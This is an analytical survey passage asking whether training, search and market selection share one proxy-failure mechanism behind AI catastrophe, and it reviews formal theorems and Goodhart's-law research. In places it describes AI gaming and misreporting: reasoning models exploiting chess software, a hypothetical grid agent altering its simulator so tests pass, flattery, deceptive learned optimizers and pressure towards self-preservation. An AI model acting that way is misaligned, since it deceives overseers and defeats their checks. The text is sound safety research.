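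Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, develops this objection from a sociological perspective. According to Jedlička, the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account only ever increases the risk, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people respond to what they think is happening. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives, and that conflict could slow, reverse or redirect its development.

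The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, elections and uprisings, and explain how AI could weaken each of them. But they mostly treat these as old safeguards that fade, and say much less about new resistance that might grow as the threat becomes obvious. In their one example of an expectation that affects events in advance, companies stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to replace them, which also speeds up the decline. The GPT-4o episode was a small example of new resistance, since users' complaints helped reverse a change that user ratings had encouraged. If Jedlička is right, removing competition from the story would also remove some of the opposition that competition provokes, and the net effect would be hard to predict.

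In the table below, the main driver is the process the argument depends on most. A contributor is a process that makes the outcome worse or more likely.

| Story | Training | Inference-time search | Market selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer | Absent, since programmers set the goal | Main driver | Absent |
| Deceptive learned optimizer | Main driver, as the source of the objective | Contributor, through planning that hides the objective and acts on it | Absent, apart from the decision to deploy |
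| *What failure looks like*, Part I | Unclear, because "trial and error" may or may not mean training | Main driver | Contributor, by making bad proxies hard to abandon |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Main driver | Contributor, through the influence-seekers' own planning | Contributor, by giving them more to control |
| Production web | Unclear, because Critch and Christiano disagree about its role | Contributor, to an unclear extent | Main driver |
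| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Unclear, because the authors don't separate it from search | Unclear, for the same reason | Main driver, if it includes states and choices between AI and people |

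## The mathematical case that the process does not matter

The best-known failure stories rely on different processes, but several researchers have proved theorems about proxies without specifying a process. These theorems are the strongest support for the unifying account. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), research on reward hacking shows that stronger optimization widens the gap between the proxy and the true goal, and that this gap comes from the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends. If so, it should matter little whether training, search or a market does the optimizing. However, the proofs need assumptions that these three processes meet to very different degrees.

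### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world as a list of features, each of which a person wants more of. The person gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of them. In symbols:

- true utility: U(s₁, …, s_L), which rises with every feature
- proxy utility: Ũ(s₁, …, s_J), which rises with every feature it covers, where J is smaller than L
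- feasible states: C(s) ≤ 0, and every feature sᵢ is at or above its lower bound bᵢ

The cost function C also rises with every feature, so resources run out and the robot has to make tradeoffs. The robot changes the world gradually until the proxy reaches its highest feasible value. If there is no highest value, the proxy grows without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot works.

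"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the world settles into a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound. If an omitted feature were above its lower bound, the robot could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy covers. This would raise the proxy, so it could not have been at its maximum. The argument applies equally to gradient descent, best-of-n or a market, provided the process reaches the maximum.

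One of their examples is a platform that recommends content. People care about its ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. None of them can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with 5 of each. A platform that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality gets about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

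Losing an omitted feature is not always bad, though. Suppose two features can't be negative and can add up to at most 5, and each unit is worth 2 for the first feature and 1 for the second. The highest possible value is 10, which requires putting all 5 units into the first feature and none into the second.

To rule out such cases, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require *compactness*, which roughly means that if you change the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than whatever utility level you chose in advance. They prove that exactly this condition guarantees that true utility ends up below any level you name, whatever incomplete proxy the robot maximizes, as long as an omitted feature can fall far enough. They stress that this happens "regardless of the optimization algorithm."

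### Neth's example and two better conditions

Neth accepts the result about omitted features but argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. In Neth's example, we care about happiness, x, and beauty, y. True utility is x + y, neither feature can be negative, and the feasible states satisfy

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best feasible state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the proxy counts only happiness. At its maximum there is no beauty, so 2ʸ is 1 and 2ˣ can be 19. Happiness is then log₂ 19, or about 4.25, which is also the total.

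| Starting state (x, y) | True utility at the start | True utility when the proxy is at its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 |

Compactness holds in both rows, but only the world that starts at (3, 3) gets worse. Compactness alone is too weak a condition, because it guarantees harm only if the lower bound is low enough. If beauty could fall to −10, true utility would end at about −5.7, a large loss from either starting point.

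Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a floor. For example, 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) always lies between 0 and 1. It ranks states in the same order as x + y, so maximizing happiness from (3, 3) still makes things worse. But compactness fails, because every state has a utility of at least 0, however far its features fall.

Neth proposes two conditions instead. One, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every best feasible state contains more than the minimum of at least one omitted feature. When it holds, maximizing the proxy can't produce the best state. The condition holds from both starting points, since the best state contains 3.32 units of beauty.

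*Actual Balance* holds when the proxy omits a feature that is now above its minimum, and every feasible world without that feature would be worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves us worse off than when we started. The condition holds at (3, 3), because no world without beauty scores more than 4.25, but not at (2, 2).

Actual Balance is often plausible. Neth gives the example of an academic department that counts publications. Extra papers might make up for a small drop in their significance, but no number of papers would make up for all of them being worthless. Most of the theorem's conclusion comes from this condition, under which losing the feature entirely would be worse than doing nothing. The theorem shows that maximizing the proxy will lead to that loss.

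These results describe where optimization ends, and Neth acknowledges that they don't cover the short run. Starting from (2, 2), an optimizer could first use spare resources to raise happiness to 4. True utility would rise from 4 to 6, then fall to 4.25 as the optimizer traded beauty away. Another optimizer might destroy all the beauty first, lowering true utility to 2 before it rose to 4.25. Both reach the same state, but whether stopping halfway would be very good or very bad depends on the path.

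### Proxies that leave nothing out

A proxy can also cover every feature but give some of them the wrong weight. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study these *tradeoff proxies*, partly in response to Neth. They define an optimizer only by its effects. It takes a probability distribution over states of the world and returns a new one, depending on its power k:

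1. If k is 0, the distribution stays the same.
2. As k rises, the average proxy score never falls.
3. As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states with scores at or near the maximum.

Ordinary best-of-n and the idealized form of training with a KL penalty both fit this definition. A proxy counts as catastrophic only if every such optimizer drives true value to its lowest possible level from any starting distribution that gives every state a nonzero probability.

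In one example, an AI runs a restaurant and, like its owner, cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Cross and colleagues consider the states in which the AI can't improve one feature without reducing the other. They prove that if the owner dislikes any of these states, some proxy that rewards both features will lead every optimizer to a result at least as bad as that state. For example, the restaurant might serve as many meals as possible without satisfying any customers.

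A single error in the proxy can also be enough to cause a disaster. Two railway switches have four possible settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. If a proxy gets the first three values right but gives the crash a 1, every optimizer will choose the crash. Twenty switches have over a million settings, and one wrong value could still be disastrous.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes errors that are small rather than few. Suppose reaching a goal earns 100 points but is followed by 1,000 steps without reward, an average of about 0.1 points per step. If the proxy mistakenly gives 5 points for each step spent holding something that helps reach the goal, such as money, a system that maximizes its average score will hold the money forever.

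Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they show only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Their definition also leaves out the cases where the process matters most. If the railway proxy gave both the crash and the best setting a value of 1, one optimizer could choose the crash and another the best setting. This proxy would not count as catastrophic, because it doesn't lead every optimizer to disaster.

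*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves a milder result, that an AI agent with limited resources will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover. Wang and Huang say this holds for any alignment method. They adapt an economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers shift effort away from tasks that are hard to measure.

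Suppose a support chatbot divides its effort between politeness, which customers rate, and accuracy, which they can't check. The company values both equally, and each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, so the ideal split is 50–50. If the chatbot gives equal weight to the ratings and to the company's real priorities, the split becomes 80–20 in favor of politeness. Total value falls about 5% below the ideal, but the company could still be much better off than with no chatbot.

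### How much information a safe objective needs

None of these models distinguishes a catastrophe from an ordinary loss in a way that fits the usual worry about AI, which concerns a system indifferent to what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) tries to do this. It considers an AI that knows its environment very well and chooses the policy whose outcomes have the highest expected proxy reward. The paper defines catastrophe using two reference points.

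*Contemporary value* is the best expected result from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or about what people want. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there. *Primordial value* is the best expected result when a very capable AI maximizes a goal chosen without any such information. Marklund and colleagues expect primordial value to be far lower, because the AI would rearrange the world into something unlike the one people value. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between these two values.

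Random behavior is safe in this model because doing great damage takes skill. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to write a change that engineers would accept. But a highly capable agent rewarded for preventing outages might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passed the tests. These changes would reduce small outages but create a serious risk of a huge one.

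Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's preferences a safe proxy must contain. In a simple version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, independently of the others. Let p be the probability that an outcome is safe, a the probability that the agent can bring about a given outcome, and v the required probability of a safe result, with v larger than p. Then

bits needed ≥ (1/a) × [v log₂(v/p) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − p))]

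The part in square brackets measures how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/a appears because many safe outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to identify alternatives. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is achievable, and the designer wants a 90% chance of safety, the designer needs at least about 8.5 million bits, or one megabyte. A person's choice between two replies supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 8.5 million comparisons, which is a lot of work but possible.

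Marklund and colleagues expect much larger numbers. They estimate that describing one possible future for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of them. But identifying a safe future takes that much information only if safe futures are extraordinarily rare. If one in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough. The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which similar outcomes are grouped and share the same reward, and they argue that the designer would still need a very large amount of information. But in that version, learning about one group still reveals nothing about the others, whereas people can often apply a general rule, such as not causing blackouts, to very different situations.

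The same paper has a more hopeful theorem, called *Goldilocks' Law*. Suppose the agent maximizes λ times its expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from a set of uninformed policies. Marklund and colleagues interpret λ as optimization pressure. If some of the uninformed policies are really better than others, then some proxy with very little information, combined with some λ, improves on contemporary value. In practice, developers can limit the pressure by stopping training early or keeping a model close to its starting point, but the theorem doesn't give them a way to find the right amount.

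*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) later replaced both reference points. *Baseline value* is now the value of what happens if nobody deploys the AI. *Orthogonal value* is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences and follows the simplest possible probability distribution. In the computer game Minecraft, this might mean filling the world with random blocks, or with nothing but air. Either would destroy a city that players spent years building, though neither would be as bad as a city designed to horrify them.

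The new definition also has degrees. Performance V is *η-catastrophic*, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In a small grid world, Marklund and colleagues calculate a baseline value of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0. An agent that achieves 3.9 or less has lost at least half of the value people stood to keep, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic.

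They changed the definition because the old one depended on what a very capable AI with an unrelated goal would achieve, which is not obvious. They also note that random actions could do great damage in some environments, so whether random behavior is safe depends on the environment. Because the new definition doesn't mention an optimizer, it can describe harm from training, search or a market on the same scale, but that doesn't show that the three cause harm in the same way. The March theorem still uses the old reference points.

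### Checking the assumptions against training, search and markets

| | Proxy | Possible outcomes | Optimizer | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Fixed in the main theorems | Fixed by resources and lower bounds | One robot | Reached in the long run |
| Neth | Fixed | Fixed in the same way | One process, without strategic interaction | Reached in the long run |
| Cross and colleagues | Fixed | Fixed, and each has some chance at the start | One agent | Approached as power grows without limit |
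| Wang and Huang | Fixed | Limited by a fixed budget of effort | One agent | The agent behaves as if it had reached it |
| Marklund and colleagues, March 2026 | Fixed before the agent learns about its environment | Fixed | One agent | Reached, except in Goldilocks' Law |

A fixed proxy is most realistic for inference-time search, because the reward model normally stays the same while a chatbot drafts its replies. Developers may also keep the reward fixed during a training run, but they can revise it before the next one. In a market, buyers can change what they care about at any time, as ChatGPT's users did when they complained about flattery, although companies' interest in profit is steadier.

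Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider the case where a person can revise the proxy at regular intervals. They prove that true utility will improve if the proxy always covers the features that currently matter most relative to their cost, the robot wastes no resources, and it can't change the world too much between revisions. Without the limits on waste and speed, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch the robot off immediately. So once people can correct the proxy, the process matters again, because some processes leave more time for corrections than others. Meta's training run on heart emojis took a day or two, long enough to check the model along the way. Best-of-n finishes in seconds, though the company can check the chosen reply before sending it. Market selection may take years, which leaves more time for corrections, but nobody can switch a market off.

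Neth objects that this remedy requires measuring the same features that were too hard to measure before. A more modest strategy is to stop whenever things start getting worse, which requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling. Even this can be difficult, since the harm may appear late or have another cause.

The set of possible outcomes is also fixed in best-of-n, where it is every reply the model could write. In training it is fixed in principle, since the network has a fixed number of weights, but reinforcement learning can't reward a reply the model never tries. Cross and colleagues require only that every state starts with a nonzero probability, so a reply can meet their condition and still be too rare to turn up in training.

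Markets fit this assumption less well because companies keep inventing products and finding new resources. In Neth's example, suppose growth raised the limit from 20 to 100. Maximizing happiness from (3, 3) would still eliminate beauty, but the extra happiness would make up for the loss, leaving true utility at about 6.63, slightly above the 6 it started with.

The theorems about omitted features also assume that improving one feature means giving up some of another. Land and money are scarce, so the assumption suits an economy or an AI that controls many resources. It suits a single chatbot reply less well, because a reply that solves the problem needn't be any less friendly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that reward models also fail because their scores are unreliable for unusual outputs. This could happen even if a reward model had learned to consider every feature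 people care about.

Training and best-of-n usually have one optimizer in the relevant sense, since developers combine several rewards into a single score. A market has many participants who want different things. *Smooth markets* (2020) models companies that learn by following gradients and finds that, in general, they don't jointly maximize any function. They don't maximize total profit, for example, because each company counts what it gains from a deal but not what the other side loses. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* analyzes an idealized market whose equilibrium does maximize some combination of the participants' interests. But that combination depends on what they want and what they owned at the start, so it needn't match any proxy chosen in advance. The theorems could still apply if competition happened to push one measure, such as production, to its maximum.

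The assumption that the process reaches the maximum is the hardest one for all three processes to meet. If the reply with the highest score appears once in a million drafts, a search over 1,000 drafts has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Training stops after a limited number of steps and may never discover the most rewarding behavior. In a market, a company can survive by doing better than its rivals, even if a much more profitable strategy exists.

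Marklund and colleagues present their March results as applying to any objective that current AI development produces. But they also point out that developers often stop training early and deploy models with fixed weights, and that the resulting model isn't explicitly optimizing such an objective. It might still behave as if it were, but they leave the question of when to future work. A powerful planner with an explicit, unchanging goal, such as Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, comes much closer to meeting the assumptions, especially if it controls enough resources to make large tradeoffs.

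## Whether the single explanation depends on shifting meanings

Informal arguments about AI risk can change the meaning of "optimization" partway through, whereas a theorem about proxies uses one definition throughout. The word may refer to training in one sentence and to competition between companies in the next, so the argument can seem to prove something about both when each step holds for only one. Philosophers call this mistake *equivocation*. We can check for it by picking one process and seeing whether every step still holds when "optimization" refers only to that process.

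### One argument, three processes

The unifying account comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Strong optimization of an imperfect proxy harms the target.
2. Training, deployed AI agents and markets all strongly optimize imperfect proxies.
3. Progress in AI makes each of these processes stronger.
4. Therefore, AI catastrophes share one cause.

| | Training | Inference-time search | Market selection |
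|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training a model hard on an imperfect reward makes it serve people worse | Searching hard for a high score on an imperfect measure gives people worse results | When buyers choose strictly by an imperfect measure, worse products spread |
| 2 | Developers train models hard on imperfect rewards | Deployed systems search hard for high scores on imperfect measures | Buyers and investors choose strictly by imperfect measures |
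| 3 | AI lets developers train harder | AI lets deployed systems search harder | AI makes buyers and investors choose more strictly |
| 4 | AI catastrophes come from training | AI catastrophes come from search | AI catastrophes come from market selection |

Premise 1 has good support for training and search if it means only that strong optimization *can* do harm. Training on hearts made Meta's chatbot less helpful, and searching over 512 mathematics solutions gave worse answers than searching over fewer. For markets, the best evidence is the simulation in which charging agents for each token made their answers much less accurate. But fining agents for mistakes made their answers more accurate, so the result depends heavily on what the market charges for. Khalaf and colleagues likewise showed that stronger search sometimes keeps helping.

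Premise 2 is clearly true of training. It is also true of search when an operator uses a reward model to pick the best of many drafts, but nobody knows how much today's models search internally for plans that serve goals of their own. Markets certainly use imperfect measures, such as ratings and profit, but it is doubtful that they select "strongly." A company may choose among a handful of support chatbots once a year, and a vendor with patient investors can survive for years without many customers.

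Premise 3 is best supported for search, since models now commonly reason at length before they answer and agents can try many actions. AI also increases optimization pressure in training, because AI judges can score far more replies than people can. However, progress improves the proxies too, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models lost less quality to over-optimization. The premise is weakest for market selection, because AI may help vendors release new versions faster, but that doesn't make customers choose more strictly.

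None of the three rival conclusions in the last row follows yet, because the experiments produced wrong sums, unhelpful replies and too many goodbyes. Each column still needs a step from these ordinary harms to catastrophe. The best-known stories make that step in different ways and rely on different processes. The example of the deceptive agent in Hubinger and colleagues' grid doesn't require an imperfect proxy, because the developers rewarded exactly what they wanted.

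The combined argument can look stronger than the argument in any single column because a reader can support each premise with the best example from any column. The mathematics experiment supports premise 1, Meta's training run supports premise 2, and long reasoning supports premise 3, but none of these is evidence about markets. For training and for search with an explicit scorer, the first three premises hold well enough to justify concern about each process separately.

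### One mechanism for rats, brains and markets

An argument that moves between processes is mistaken only if the processes differ in ways that matter. John and colleagues argue that a single mechanism explains why proxies fail in all of them. In their opening example, French officials in Hanoi in 1902 feared the plague and paid a bounty for dead rats, and later for rat tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but people began to notice live rats without tails, and some residents bred rats for the money. When the program ended, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

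In John and colleagues' terms, a *regulator* with a goal rewards or selects *agents* according to a proxy. An agent can be anything the feedback acts on, with or without a mind. The first two rows below are their examples, and the other three apply the same terms to the support chatbot.

| | Regulator | Agents | Proxy | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi | Colonial government | Residents | Rat tails | Money |
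| Drug addiction | The brain's system for setting priorities | Brain patterns that represent actions | Dopamine | Stronger connections |
| Training | Developer | Habits in the chatbot's weights | Reward | Weight updates |
| Best-of-n | Company running the chatbot | Drafts | Reward model's score | The company sends the winning draft |
| Market selection | Buyers | Vendors | Ratings | Sales |

According to John and colleagues, a pressure towards failure arises when feedback based on the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are ways to raise the proxy that don't serve the goal equally well. Breeding rats, unlike killing them, raised the proxy without serving the goal. Once the proxy brings rewards, deliberate cheating or blind trial and error will tend to lead to the easiest way to raise it. In addiction, a drug raises dopamine directly, and the brain strengthens drug-seeking as though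 it were valuable, without any deliberate cheating.

This is a claim about pressure, which other forces can hold in check. John and colleagues expect failure to become more likely as a system's causes and effects get more complicated, but acknowledge that this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing. They also say that existing mathematical models are specific to particular fields, and that it is unclear what a formal model of the common mechanism would look like.

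The journal printed 20 commentaries with the article. Several accepted the common mechanism and added examples, such as stress hormones as a proxy for animal welfare. Jonathan Bartlett objected that choosing an action is fundamentally unlike natural selection. A person can take a step that brings no benefit yet because of where it leads, whereas natural selection removes whatever doesn't work now.

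John and colleagues answered that they meant only a "functional equivalence." In both cases, consequences determine which actions or traits become common, which seems to explain why proxies can fail in both. This answer is fair for rats and peacocks but less useful for AI catastrophe, where foresight is often the main danger. A system that plans can behave well for years to gain control later. Gradient descent and markets can't plan this way, though either may help produce a system that does.

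Tuomas Pernu proposed a narrower definition, in which proxy failure occurs when one adaptive system tries to control another and the second adjusts in response. Vendors adjust to buyers, and a model in training adjusts to its reward, so both fit this definition. But the drafts in best-of-n don't react to the scorer, so the definition excludes the best laboratory evidence about search. John and colleagues' definition includes best-of-n because it allows agents to be passive.

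Another commentator, Mihnea Moldoveanu, traced the problem to agents who know more than their regulators. In one example, a salesperson earns a commission of 10% on the first million dollars of sales in a quarter, 15% on the second million and 20% on anything above that. The salesperson earns $400,000 by spreading $4 million of sales evenly over the year, but $650,000 by closing them all in one quarter. The company can change the scheme, but it hired the salesperson for knowing more about selling than it does, so the salesperson will usually find another trick.

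John and colleagues replied that agents don't need to be sophisticated, as addiction shows. Each side may be right about a different process. Best-of-n can exploit a reward model without any understanding, but an AI agent that understands how people check its work has many more ways to mislead them. Moldoveanu's account therefore predicts that the danger grows with the gap in ability between AI systems and their overseers, which the general mechanism does not predict.

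Other objections concerned what counts as failure. Biologists have long debated whether a peacock's large tail is a reliable sign of health. Peter Nonacs argued that if a peahen's goal is to have many grandchildren, the tail is an accurate proxy whether or not it shows health, because her sons will inherit it and attract mates. *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies* (Fernández-Dols, 2024) went further, arguing that we shouldn't classify proxies as failures or successes. On this view, a proxy's apparent success depends on whether a society is willing to maintain the illusion that it has reached an abstract goal such as justice.

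John and colleagues thought that Fernández-Dols went too far, since an imperfect proxy can still bring people closer to a goal worth having. But they accepted that failure always depends on which goal, regulator and agents one has in mind. Unless somebody specifies the goal in advance, then, almost any result can count as proxy failure. A flattering chatbot, for example, is a failure if the goal is to get refunds paid but a success if the goal is to keep customers coming back.

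### From pressure on a model to pressure by a model

*Take Goodhart Seriously* draws the more alarming conclusion that general-purpose AI is liable to escape human control unless optimization is limited. Its framework, which it presents as independent of the learning paradigm, covers supervised learning (learning from labeled examples), reinforcement learning and other ways of fitting a model to an objective. These are all kinds of training, so a result that holds for them all doesn't automatically hold for best-of-n or a market.

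The argument begins with the ways in which a trained model falls short of even a perfectly specified objective:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

Approximation error arises because a finite network can't represent every function. Estimation error comes from limited data, and optimization error from failing to find the best weights. The paper gives early stopping as an example of a deliberate optimization error, but later recommends it as a safety measure. This is consistent, because the formula measures how far the model is from the training objective, while the danger depends on how far it is from what the developer wants. More optimization can reduce the first distance but increase the second.

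*Take Goodhart Seriously* then defines optimization pressure by considering all the models that a training procedure might produce and keeping only those whose proxy scores are in the top fraction α. The pressure grows as α shrinks. Suppose real quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the score equals quality, except that one model in 1,000 is worthless and scores 100 points too high. The top 10% of models average about 9.4 in quality, but the top 0.1% are all worthless. If the overrated models were of average quality, the top 0.1% would average 5.

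The outcome at the extreme therefore depends on whether huge errors are more common than huge successes. According to the paper, nobody can find this out in advance, but the harmful case is a plausible default because a proxy leaves out so much of what people care about.

This definition filters finished candidates by score, so it fits best-of-n more naturally than gradient descent. A chatbot can easily write 1,000 drafts, but no developer trains 1,000 frontier models and keeps the best one. The paper uses the filter as a stand-in for continued training. That may be reasonable, but further updates change which models are possible, while a filter only picks from existing ones.

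The meaning of "pressure" changes when the paper turns to examples. It first cites OpenAI's boat-racing agent, which learned to circle during training, and then describes what it calls similar behavior in more general systems. When a user told reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to beat a chess program, they often exploited flaws in the game's software once they inferred that they couldn't win fairly. Their weights didn't change during the game. The user's instruction was the proxy, and the models themselves looked for ways to satisfy it. Earlier training may have encouraged this, but the chess games alone can't show that.

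The meaning shifts further in the next part of the paper, where training "pushes" models towards behavior that preserves them and extends their abilities, and a model may then be "incentivized" to improve itself. Training can push a model simply by giving certain behavior high scores, but a model has an incentive to improve itself only if it represents a future benefit and acts to get it.

Hubinger and colleagues' work on learned optimizers connects training and search, since training can produce a model that searches. *Take Goodhart Seriously* includes a version of this step, and suggests that agency plausibly arises because neural networks favor simple, general solutions. But training and the model's search are still two processes in sequence, and the model may optimize for something that training never scored. Much of the argument depends on a claim offered only as plausible, and the theorems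 about proxy scores don't strengthen that claim.

### Counting the same evidence more than once

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a single episode, but it could reasonably be cited in three different arguments. A writer on training can point to the reward based on thumbs-up ratings, a writer on selection to the A/B test, and a writer on competition to the company's wish for more daily users.

Suppose somebody gives the unifying account a 20% chance of being true and thinks the episode is four times as likely if it is true than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the episode should raise that chance to 50%. Counting the same episode three times, once for each process, would raise it to 94%. The episode does support a claim about the steps acting together, because the reward and the A/B test both relied on users' approval, but it doesn't show that either step would have caused the same trouble alone.

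John and colleagues list about two dozen examples of proxy failure, from monetary policy to newborn marsupials. They drew each one from an existing description of a failure, in a few cases their own, so the list leaves out proxies that kept working. It is good evidence that failures occur in many fields, but it can't show how often they occur or whether stronger optimization makes them more likely.

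Laboratory results can also fail to apply to companies. John and colleagues call AI "an ideal microcosm" for studying Goodhart's law, and experiments on reward models do give the most exact numbers in this literature. But a laboratory search may consider many more candidates than a market does. Suppose 1% of candidates exploit the score. A search over 512 drafts will include at least one of them 99% of the time, but a choice among eight products will include one only 8% of the time, so a curve from the laboratory would greatly exaggerate the danger in the market.

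The curve could also understate the danger, because products aren't random draws. If all eight vendors trained their chatbots on customer ratings, all eight products might exploit those ratings. Unlike a fixed reward model, though, buyers can complain or change their criteria. In a market, the top-rated option still probably owes part of its rating to error, but quality may not start to fall at the same number of candidates as on the curve.

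### Do the remedies carry over?

If all these failures have one cause, a remedy for one process should have a useful counterpart for the others. The obvious candidate is to optimize less. Developers can stop training early or use a KL penalty, and operators can limit the number of drafts. Similarly, in economics, John and colleagues explain that the best pay incentives are weaker when the measure of performance is open to distortion, which is partly why so many companies pay fixed wages.

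However, limiting one process doesn't protect against another. In Gans's example with three replies, picking the best of 100 drafts from an untrained chatbot lowered quality about as much as very strong training with a single draft. *Take Goodhart Seriously* proposes two limits that apply during training: early stopping and less model capacity. Less capacity might also make a model worse at planning, but neither measure limits how many drafts an operator asks for or how long a deployed agent keeps trying.

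Search is hard to cap precisely in a reasoning model. The operator can limit the length of the reasoning or the number of actions, but can't easily count how many plans the model considered, whereas the operator of a best-of-n system knows exactly how many drafts it writes. A tight limit on a reasoning model may also cut out the steps in which it would have checked its work.

For markets, optimizing less would mean weaker competition, which could backfire because competition also restrains proxy failure inside companies. John and colleagues illustrate what can happen without competition by retelling a story, which they call apocryphal, about a Soviet factory. Officials rewarded it for the number of nails it made, so it produced millions of flimsy ones. When they rewarded weight instead, it made a single enormous nail. Early stopping has no comparable side effect, because the reward doesn't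 restrain another process that would get worse without it.

Rules that change what the market rewards are a better counterpart to correcting a faulty reward. John and colleagues mention pollution taxes, which make companies pay a cost they would otherwise ignore. A procurement rule could do the same for chatbots by requiring buyers to trace the refunds promised in 100 randomly chosen chats. If a chatbot makes false promises in 5% of chats, this check will find at least one about 99% of the time. If it makes them in one chat in 1,000, the check will miss the problem about 90% of the time. The rule therefore suits common failures much better than rare disasters.

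A rule that binds every company removes the disadvantage of keeping human checks while rivals drop theirs. That problem hardly exists inside a single training run, where a KL penalty works whether or not rivals use one. Competition matters there only because it may lead the developer to loosen the penalty.

Keeping the proxy secret is another remedy that works for some processes and not others. Haig, one of the commentators, suggested that people may strive harder for excellence when they don't know how others will judge their work. Secrecy could help against vendors who tailor a product to a known test, or against an AI agent that tries to guess how people will score it. It does little against gradient descent or best-of-n, because the reward model's scores are used to update the model or pick its output even if the model has no information about how they are produced.

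Using several different proxies carries over better. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues recommended this in their commentary, with examples from brains, societies and game-playing AI. John and colleagues agreed that it can reduce the risk, but warned that a system that ranks its options consistently is still, in effect, using one combined score. Using several proxies helps only if some of them detect problems that the others miss, and GPT-4o's several reward signals didn't prevent its flattery.

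In response to the commentaries, John and colleagues also distinguished two kinds of failure with opposite remedies. In *closed* proxy failure, the proxy gets worse because people or processes optimize for it, so relying on it more tends to add to the harm. In *open* proxy failure, the proxy is inadequate for other reasons, and relying on it more may even help. One commentator had criticized quotas for women and minorities partly because they leave many victims of discrimination unprotected. John and colleagues replied that this seems to be a reason for wider quotas. Customer ratings that never tracked whether problems were solved are also an open failure, and optimizing for them less wouldn't make them more informative.

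### A shared mechanism or a shared description

The unifying account can hold even though the three processes are physically different. The winner's curse, for example, applies both to auctions, where people bid money, and to best-of-n, where a computer ranks text. The same reasoning about errors explains both, and it correctly predicts that the disappointment shrinks when the measurements improve. An abstract pattern can therefore be a real explanation, though it explains less about how large the loss will be or whether it will be disastrous.

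The processes may also compound, which is probably the best practical reason to consider them together. If a developer keeps training a chatbot on its own highest-scoring drafts, small effects of search accumulate in the weights. John and colleagues also adopt the idea of *proxy complementarity* from a commentator, Watve. It means that several parties gain from inflating the same proxy. Scientific journals and their authors both benefit when a journal's citation score rises, so neither has much reason to object to the inflation. If a developer, a vendor and a buyer all judge a chatbot by customer ratings, each may approve flaws introduced at the previous step. To predict compounding, we need to know which process feeds into which and whether they share a proxy.

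If training, search and selection share a mechanism, three predictions follow that wouldn't follow from a shared description alone. The three processes should exploit the same flaws when they use the same flawed score. Giving each an extra way to raise the score without helping the target should increase the loss on the target in all three, as John and colleagues' hypothesis about complexity implies. That loss should also depend mainly on how far the proxy score has risen and much less on which process raised it. Gao and colleagues' comparison of training with best-of-n partly supports the last prediction, since the two looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score but still didn't match.

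Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic task could be used for a test that includes selection among agents. Researchers could start with one model and one set of problems, then shorten the answers in three ways: by training the model with a penalty for each token, by keeping the shortest of several drafts, and by letting agents with long answers go bankrupt. They would then compare accuracy at equal length.

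If accuracy fell by about the same amount in all three processes, and for the same reason, a common mechanism would be a good explanation. But training might teach the model to calculate correctly in fewer words, which picking the shortest draft can't do. In that case all three processes would still fit the phrase "optimizing an imperfect proxy," but we couldn't use the phrase to predict which of them reduced accuracy.
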